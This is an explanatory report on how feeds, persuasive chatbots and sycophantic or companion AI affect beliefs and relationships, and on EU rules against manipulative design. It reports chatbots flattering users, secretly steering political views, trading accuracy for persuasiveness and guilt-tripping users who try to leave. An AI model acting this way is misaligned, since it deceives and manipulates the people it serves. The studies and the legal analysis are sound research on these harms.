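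Across the 47 countries, the gap in life satisfaction between students with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school was about six times the gap between light and heavy users of social media.

Friends can also keep each other on a platform that none of them much likes. In the *World Happiness Report*, Sunstein describes a study in which many young people would demand a significant sum to give up Instagram or TikTok, but would pay to have the same app removed from their whole community. This is rational, because someone who quits alone misses the jokes and the party invitations, but if everyone quits, the invitations go out some other way.

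Experiments that pay individuals to leave social media may understate the benefit of leaving, because being left out can cancel part of it.

### Testing a "Trust" button

If feeds damage trust partly by rewarding the wrong posts, platforms could change the reward. Researchers have tested this in simulations of Facebook by adding a "Trust" button beside the "Like" button.

Almost all social media users say that sharing accurate information is important to them. But in a survey of people who used TikTok, X, Instagram and LinkedIn, 51% said they would reshare something that might be inaccurate if they thought their network would find it engaging, and 90% were confident that such posts would earn likes and positive comments. One explanation is that many people who don't want to deceive anyone have learned to spread falsehoods because doing so earns them likes.

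In one set of experiments, participants rewarded for sharing interesting posts shared more of them, whether true or false, while those rewarded for sharing accurate posts learned to share accurate ones, including dull ones. After the rewards stopped, people who had learned to expect rewards for misinformation continued to share more of it than others did.

A platform could put this into practice by adding a Trust button. People clicked Trust more often on accurate posts than on inaccurate ones, even when the accurate posts went against their own politics. Their likes depended more on whether a post favored their political side. When participants received Trusts for what they shared, they shared more accurate posts and fewer false ones, and the effect grew with practice.

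Although the experiments didn't test this, a platform could go further and add predicted Trusts to its ranking formula, with a weight like the ones for comments and shares. Ranking would then depend partly on whether people find a post credible, as well as on whether they react to it.

The experiments also tested the Trust button under easier conditions than a real platform would provide. Participants received feedback that reliably rewarded accuracy, whereas real users may not know what is accurate, and campaigners could organise supporters to click Trust on anything that helped their cause. The results are good evidence that rewards shape what people share, but the experiments didn't measure whether more accurate feeds would make people trust each other or their institutions.

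## What conversational AI does to beliefs and relationships

A chatbot writes each message for one reader and adapts the next to that reader's reply, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that other people have written. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she opposes a higher minimum wage because it would close the café where her son works. The chatbot can respond within seconds with an answer about small cafés, and give a different one if the first doesn't satisfy her. She may then rate the conversation, and the company can train later versions on her rating. Simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that training a chatbot on ratings from the people it influences can produce manipulation.

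A company or campaign could use a persuasive chatbot to change people's opinions. An agreeable chatbot could make people worse at settling differences with others by siding with them too readily, even if it doesn't change their opinions. Researchers have tested both possibilities on thousands of people.

### Nine minutes of argument

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of persuasion, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes to a model that the researchers had told to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group had no such conversation.

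The leading models of early 2025 shifted people's views by about 9 to 12 points. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shifted readers' views by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over generic ones. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

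People should be harder to persuade about a presidential candidate than about a policy issue, because most have thought more about the candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of that lasted a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about four times the average effect of the advertisements researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The effect exceeded 10 points on a less familiar question,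 a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

### What made chatbots more persuasive, and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the chatbots to see what made them more persuasive. Much of the gain in persuasiveness came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from a huge body of text and shapes how it behaves in conversation.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion (points) | Accuracy of its claims |
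|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 | Higher, if post-training was the same |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 | 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | For the newer GPT-4o, 62% accurate instead of 78% |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 | 2.2 percentage points fewer accurate claims |

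With the reply-picking method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without depending on a large company or being restricted by its safeguards.

Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive, which is surprising. The researchers gave some models each person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age and party. This added about 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. In a single political conversation, general methods increased persuasion far more than personalisation did, although many people fear that AI will persuade by finding each person's particular weaknesses.

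The most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims. Instructing chatbots to use evidence made them more persuasive than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Lin and colleagues also found that the models persuaded mainly with facts and evidence.

Many of those claims were false. In the British experiments, 81% were accurate overall, but the methods that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims in one short conversation runs out of good ones. In the election experiments, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate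 claims in all three countries (the United States, Canada and Poland), even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average chatbot in the study.

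A system tuned to say whatever persuades people doesn't select claims because they are true. This fits Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence, even though giving people evidence is normally the opposite of manipulation. Users also can't easily tell the 70% of claims that are sound from the rest.

### Signing a petition

Opinions reported in a survey matter less if people don't act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Across two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in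 the first and 19.7 in the second.

Factual arguments were the most effective method for changing opinions but the least effective for getting people to sign, though they still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. A chatbot free to combine all seven approaches the researchers tested, from emotional appeals to helping people plan when they would act, raised it by 23.7 points.

The researchers explain this as two separate effects. The chatbots changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. Campaigners would value those signatures, but getting them is more like reminding supporters to vote than converting opponents. Signing a petition also takes very little effort, and the researchers had paid everyone to listen.

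### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Persuasive chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A chatbot then answered those reasons in a three-round conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the chatbot's claims and judged nearly all of them true.

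*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which conversations with chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.45 standard deviations on average. That is large compared with any effect researchers have achieved by changing a feed. It also counts against the idea that chatbots have to be inaccurate to persuade people. But a chatbot arguing that the moon landings happened has much more evidence to use than one arguing for some of the political positions that other researchers assigned.

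This encouraging result depends on believers sitting through the conversation, but someone who thinks the government staged a terrorist attack may never ask a chatbot to argue the other side.

### Hidden persuasion in ordinary use

That weakness applies equally to harmful persuasion. In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. In ordinary use, people mostly ask chatbots about other things.

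A company could try to get around this by having its chatbot bring up politics. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those insertions were obvious, but Velez and colleagues tested whether a subtler attempt could succeed.

Researchers built a chatbot platform with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for another eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation. The other versions had no such instructions. At the end, some people who had used an ordinary version had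 a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views on basic income (s.d.) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (not significant) | 21 |

The secretly persuasive chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, even though the researchers had picked a topic related to jobs and money and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the people using this version had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform for everyone, but 40% still never saw a mention. When the chatbot raised the subject, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

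The tenfold difference in effect somewhat exaggerates how weak the hidden arguments were. The secret instructions raised the share of people who met the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points, so the effect on each person reached was about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, whereas some hidden remarks were weeks old when their effect was measured. If the open conversation's effect had faded to 40% of its initial size, as happened after a month with GPT-4o in Britain, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations, or roughly twice the effect of the hidden remarks per person reached. More frequent remarks might not have persuaded people much more, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded.

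People who used the secretly persuasive version were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11), but their trust in the platform didn't measurably fall. This is one of the few tests of what happens when people begin to suspect a hidden influence. Mild suspicion seems to have put them off the product without making them feel betrayed, though they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

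A determined company could go further than the researchers did by training the model to persuade, instead of only instructing it to do so, and by making it argue more forcefully. But people would then be more likely to notice, and outsiders could expose the change by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions. The effect would probably be smaller on topics where people have firmer views than they do on basic income. People also rarely discuss elections with chatbots. The subject came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026.

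For now, this supports the sceptics on the size of the effect. It doesn't resolve the objection to hidden influence itself, because a chatbot that secretly argues against its user's opinions is a clear case of what Susser and colleagues call a manipulative practice.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A chatbot can flatter its user in any conversation, but it can argue about politics only when the subject comes up. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version praised and agreed with almost anything. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new version "too sycophant-y and annoying", and that the company admitted it had focused too heavily on short-term feedback from users.

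OpenAI explained that it had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened other rewards that kept sycophancy in check. The company's tests before the launch looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Facebook made a similar mistake with notifications, when sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. In both cases, a short test measured people's immediate reactions but not what they would think later. OpenAI is the only source for what went wrong in its training, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Sycophancy predates that update, however. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said developers had deliberately trained a chatbot to flatter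 after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

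That figure is a gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, so a typical model endorsed the action more than twice as often as people did.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average, with rates from 18% for Google's Gemini to 79% for Qwen, a Chinese model. In a third set of requests, about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved of the act 47% of the time.

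In one of the Reddit posts, someone asked whether it was wrong to have left a bag of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered that it wasn't wrong and added, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable". Its answer blamed the park for not providing bins.

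The Reddit comparison makes people look sterner than they are. Humans score 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster, and strangers on a forum have no friendship to protect. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, which had published the study, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that training on users' preferences predictably produces sycophancy, but doubted that highly rated online comments represent how people respond to each other in real life. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's observation that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically", and a warning that a less agreeable chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less useful.

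Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people give a chatbot. An editor, an assistant and a neutral adviser should agree with someone to different degrees, and users often treat one chatbot as all three. The team had compared chatbots with people who had no stake in the dispute because many users regard AI as a neutral outsider. Judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. The team conceded that nobody knows whether close friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do.

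This dispute affects how alarming the 49% is. The figure is less alarming if a friend would also have excused the rubbish, but a user who thinks she is getting a neutral opinion is mistaken in either case.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

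| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

For the real conflicts, the changes were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. One likely reason is that the sycophantic replies rarely mentioned how the other person might see things.

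People nevertheless preferred the flattery. They rated it as better advice, trusted the chatbot's competence and integrity 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to come back. Making the chatbot sound less human didn't reduce its influence on their judgement of the dispute. Telling them that a machine had written the reply didn't reduce it either, although they trusted the reply less. The influence was stronger on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described a chatbot that had merely agreed with them in words like "fair" and "honest".

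This is good evidence that an agreeable reply and a critical one lead people to different conclusions about a quarrel. It is weaker evidence about flattery in particular, because the experiments had no neutral reply to compare it with. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. (Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version, but found that people often read it as approval.)

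*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In a test on 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a neutral conversation did. The test didn't measure apologies, so both studies' findings could be true. Still, comparing flattery with criticism probably makes its harm look larger than comparing it with neutral advice would.

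The experiments also measured intentions right after one conversation. Nobody checked whether the participants later made up with their friends and relatives.

### Companions that don't want the user to go

Companion apps offer chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner. These apps have a strong commercial reason to keep people talking, and several American states now regulate them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined what happens when users say goodbye.

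"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" examined 1,200 farewells that users sent to chatbots on six companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, people sent up to 14 times as many further messages after such replies as after an ordinary goodbye.

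People mostly stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment, and the reply works against the user's wish to leave just after she has stated it. This makes it a clearer case of manipulation than a ranked feed. The tactic is visible, like the guilt-tripping "cancel" button, so it counts as manipulation on Klenk's account but less clearly on one that requires hidden influence.

People who recognised the manipulation were more inclined to quit the app and to speak badly of it. One of the six apps, designed for mental wellbeing, never used these tactics, so a companion app can be built without them.

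### Whether machines replace people as confidants

Someone who trusts a chatbot could come to trust other people less, or could simply have one more adviser. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. A survey like this doesn't distinguish teenagers who have nobody else to talk to from those who stop calling a friend, though the second group loses more by confiding in a machine.

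Ibrahim and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence. Early in 2026 they recruited 1,364 Americans and gave most of them a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Over three weeks, each of these people had 12 conversations about personal problems, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers then compared the sycophantic version with the neutral one.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also reported being less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). But they spent as much time with other people as before and felt no less understood by them.

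The chatbot seems to have added to the understanding people got from others more than it replaced it, because the gap narrowed as people felt more understood by the chatbot. With the neutral version, people felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic version, the difference was only 0.13 points, and the people for whom it shrank most tended to be less satisfied. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from a machine raises the standard by which people judge their friends, so that a friend who is tired, or who asks an awkward question about what the user did, compares badly.

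A separate experiment on 592 people fits this explanation. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations), and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). If they acted on that feeling, they would skip some conversations with friends, but the three-week experiment found no sign that people withdrew.

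The fall in satisfaction was small, and it was one of the study's exploratory measures, so the finding needs to be replicated. The researchers also chose topics where the user might be making a mistake, which gave flattery more chance to do harm. The study compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, so it doesn't show that using a chatbot is worse for friendships than not using one.

Offering people a choice of chatbot may not help. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They didn't rate its advice as more useful, but said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

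Myra Cheng, quoted by Stanford (2026), raises a larger worry, that people who rely on agreeable chatbots will forget how to handle difficult social situations. This could take years to appear, so three weeks is too short to test for it. It would probably appear first in teenagers, who are still learning social skills such as apologising, but all the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments were adults. None of these experiments included the standard question about whether most people can be trusted, so they can't show whether confiding in a chatbot changes how people regard strangers.

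## European law on manipulative design and recommender risks

If a companion app makes users feel guilty for leaving, lawmakers can respond in three ways. They can ban the tactic, make the company assess and reduce the harm the tactic might do, or make the company let users turn it off. The European Union does all three, and each requires a regulator to prove something different.

| Strategy | Main rules | What a regulator has to prove |
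|---|---|---|
| Ban a technique | Digital Services Act, Article 25; AI Act, Article 5(1)(a); the proposed Digital Fairness Act's blacklist | The company used the technique and, under some bans, it distorted decisions or was likely to cause harm |
| Require companies to assess and reduce risk | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | The company's assessment or its safeguards were inadequate |
| Give users information and a choice | Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38; the proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | The explanation or option was missing, hard to find or didn't work |

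None of these rules requires a regulator to measure a change in people's opinions, as researchers studying feeds have tried to do. This makes the rules easier to enforce, but it also means a successful case isn't evidence that a feed changed anyone's beliefs.

### Banning deceptive interfaces

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, contains most of the rules for feeds. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the strictest of them, which apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

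Article 25 of the DSA forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The preamble covers designs that do this "on purpose or in effect", so a regulator doesn't need to prove intent. In this respect the law is broader than accounts of manipulation that require the influence to be deliberately hidden.

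In other respects the article is narrow. It covers only online platforms, which spread users' posts to the public, so it probably doesn't apply to an app on which people talk only to a chatbot. It also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, including many common sales tricks. Finally, it is a rule about interfaces, which clearly include a misleading button but less clearly include a feed's choice of posts.

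The Commission has used Article 25 against X's blue checkmark. It announced a preliminary finding in July 2024, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for the checkmark and two transparency breaches. The dispute over the checkmark was about what it led users to believe about an account, and the Commission didn't have to show that anyone's politics had changed. X challenged the decision in court.

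### Explaining the feed and offering another one

Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some matter more than others. Platforms must also describe any options users have to change these criteria. A platform can probably comply without publishing its weights or the patterns its models have learned. The explanation could make the influence of ranking less hidden, but only for people who read the terms.

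Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each feed that isn't based on profiling (using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour). That version doesn't have to be chronological, although the rule is often described as a right to a chronological feed. A platform could instead show everybody the day's most commented posts, which would involve no profiling but would still favour whatever started the most arguments.

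The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram switched users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember users' choice and make the non-profiled feed easier to reach. Meta appealed.

This strategy probably improves people's control over their feeds more than their relations with each other, since a chronological feed didn't make people less hostile to the other party in the experiments on Facebook and X.

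### Making platforms assess and reduce risk

Under Article 34, the largest platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and before they launch any feature likely to affect those risks critically. The risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, children and people's physical and mental wellbeing, and gender-based violence

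Platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to each of these risks. Article 35 then requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing how they rank content.

Suppose a video app's data show that teenagers who linger on sad videos soon get a feed made up mostly of sad videos. If the company's risk assessment ignores this, the Commission can find a breach of Article 34 without identifying any teenager who became depressed. If the company notices the problem but responds only with a break reminder that nearly everyone dismisses, the Commission can argue that the measure is ineffective and breaches Article 35.

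The Commission's first completed case of this kind took less than four months. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave people in France and Spain points for watching videos and inviting friends. It suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards without first assessing whether they were addictive. TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards from the EU, and in August the Commission made that promise legally binding without having to prove that anyone had become addicted.

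However, a company can easily give up rewards in a spin-off app. It has much more to lose if the risk comes from the feed that earns its money. The company also writes the first assessment of that risk, though outside auditors review it. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the DSA's scope and enforcement are not enough to prevent harmful design. They see such design as a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement.

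The Commission has been more specific about children. *Digital Regulation*, an overview by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes guidance that platforms should turn off autoplay, push notifications and "streaks" (rewards for using an app every day) by default for minors, and add safeguards to built-in chatbots. Under the guidance, feeds should also give more weight to what children say they want than to how they behave. Milli and colleagues tried a similar approach, ranking tweets by stated preferences, with mixed results.

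### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission's main cases about feeds concern compulsive use and mental health. It opened investigations of TikTok in February 2024 and of Facebook and Instagram that May, both covering addictive design and "rabbit holes".

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It said TikTok had failed to assess properly how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long children spent on the app at night. It also considered TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss, and said its parental controls required time and skill from parents.

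The Commission suggested that TikTok would have to change the basic design of the app, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender system. TikTok rejected the Commission's findings as false.

Preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook followed in July 2026. On 6 November the European Commission issued a preliminary finding about what TikTok's recommender system shows people, rather than how long it keeps them there. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type TikTok recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for children and vulnerable adults. The finding covers both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its efforts to reduce it.

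This "rabbit hole" is closer to the invented case of the widower whose feed fills up with videos about loss than to the political kind that critics associate with YouTube. Philosophers disagree about whether such a feed manipulates him, but under Articles 34 and 35 the Commission only has to show that the risk was foreseeable and that TikTok dealt with it badly.

A preliminary finding is the Commission's case against a company, not a ruling. The company can see the evidence and reply, and the Commission can then accept binding promises, drop the case, or issue a final decision with a fine. In the case over X's checkmark, the final decision came 17 months after the preliminary finding. The preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta are therefore good evidence of how the Commission reads the law, but weaker evidence that these feeds harm people.

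### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is the EU's most direct ban on manipulation by AI systems. It has applied since February 2025, and a breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban has several elements, and a regulator has to prove all of them.

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
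2. The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, to them, to someone else or to a group.

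The ban would probably not apply if a company released a chatbot like the one that researchers secretly instructed to argue against its users' views on a universal basic income. The hidden instructions might well count as a deceptive technique. But the chatbot mostly offered arguments, which people could weigh for themselves, and a slightly different survey answer is hardly a decision. Even if a few people voted differently as a result, a regulator would struggle to call that significant harm.

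The word "purposefully" seems to exclude systems that learn to manipulate without anyone wanting them to. The Commission takes a broader view in its February 2025 guidelines, which don't bind courts. It recognises that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because these techniques earn better ratings when it learns from human feedback. Chatbots in simulations by Williams and colleagues learned to manipulate users in roughly this way.

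In the guidelines' examples, whether the ban applies depends largely on harm. It covers a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone, but not a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting isn't significant harm. Nor does it cover a music service that infers listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, as long as the service avoids recommending too many depressing ones. The AI Act would therefore permit some influence that people can't perceive, though those who object to hidden influence think it is wrong whatever its effects.

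The fourth and fifth elements are the hardest to prove for an ordinary ranked feed. A regulator would have to connect the ranking to a particular decision and then to serious harm, and effects on average users have been hard to detect even in large experiments. The music example suggests that a feed that pushed a vulnerable person deeper into depression could be covered. That case would be easier to bring under the DSA, because the Commission doesn't have to show that anyone made a different decision.

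### What the Digital Fairness Act would ban

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which would extend similar rules to nearly every business that sells to consumers. The Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on it. The act would start to apply 12 months after it enters into force, and under one published timetable the whole act would be binding by 2030 at the latest (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, *Digitalregeln*).

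The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 with a regulation. A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, whereas a regulation applies directly throughout the EU. The Commission argues in the proposal's explanatory memorandum that one regulation would replace 27 national versions and reduce conflicting interpretations. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that enforcement is the more important reason, because the Commission can enforce a rule itself only if the rule applies directly.

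Article 10 of the DFA would forbid interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but Article 10 would apply to any trader with a website or an app, including the maker of a companion chatbot. It looks narrower in one respect, because its catch-all would protect only consumers' economic behaviour, while the DSA's protects people's ability to make free and informed decisions of any kind.

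The difference may matter less than it seems. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the draft counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A person who stays on an app because its goodbye message made her feel guilty has therefore made the kind of decision that consumer law protects, even if she has spent nothing.

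The draft also has a blacklist of ten dark patterns that would be illegal in all circumstances. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, gives false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups as examples. A blacklist makes a regulator's work much easier, because the regulator only has to show that an "almost sold out" notice was false. Under a general ban, it would also have to argue that the notice was likely to affect shoppers.

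In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the list but says existing law often forbids these tricks. They spread anyway because proving unfairness case by case is slow. She is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights campaign groups.

The Commission could add to the list by itself, since companies will presumably invent new tricks. Sibony and colleagues like this power but think it too limited, because it would cover only the digital practices, not the rest of the blacklist. They also call the act's title a misnomer, because most of the old directive's rules, which the act carries over, also apply to high-street shops. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether the Commission should be able to create outright bans without new legislation.

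The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in the largest cross-border cases. In those handled by national authorities, member states would have to set the maximum fine at no less than 4% of the company's turnover in the countries affected. If a company had a worldwide turnover of €100 billion, including €10 billion from those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €6 billion, while a country with the lowest permitted maximum could fine it up to €400 million.

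### An off switch for addictive features

The act is less strict about addictive design than about dark patterns. Article 17 identifies autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Companies would mostly have to let people switch such features off. The rule covers a feature if the company designed it to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would.

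Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the term "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. It now appears in both the proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) and the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026 to protect children online. The KIDS Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) would take precedence over the DFA wherever they overlap, so the DSA's older risk rules would often apply first to a large platform like TikTok.

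The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected this in its impact assessment, partly because the requirement might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) quotes Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, describing the aim as "more choice and control for consumers".

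Domínguez de Olazábal finds this unconvincing. She argues that people may enjoy a service without wanting the company to continually test ways to keep them there longer than they intended. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off unless people opted in. That figure is weak evidence of public opinion because it excludes everyone who opposed EU action, and people with strong views are more likely to answer a consultation.

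The default setting is likely to matter more than the option to change it. Most participants in the 2023 experiment on X were already using the ranked feed, although a chronological one was available. Some surely preferred it, but others may never have thought about the setting. Similarly, an off switch for autoplay is less useful to people who haven't noticed that autoplay keeps them up too late.

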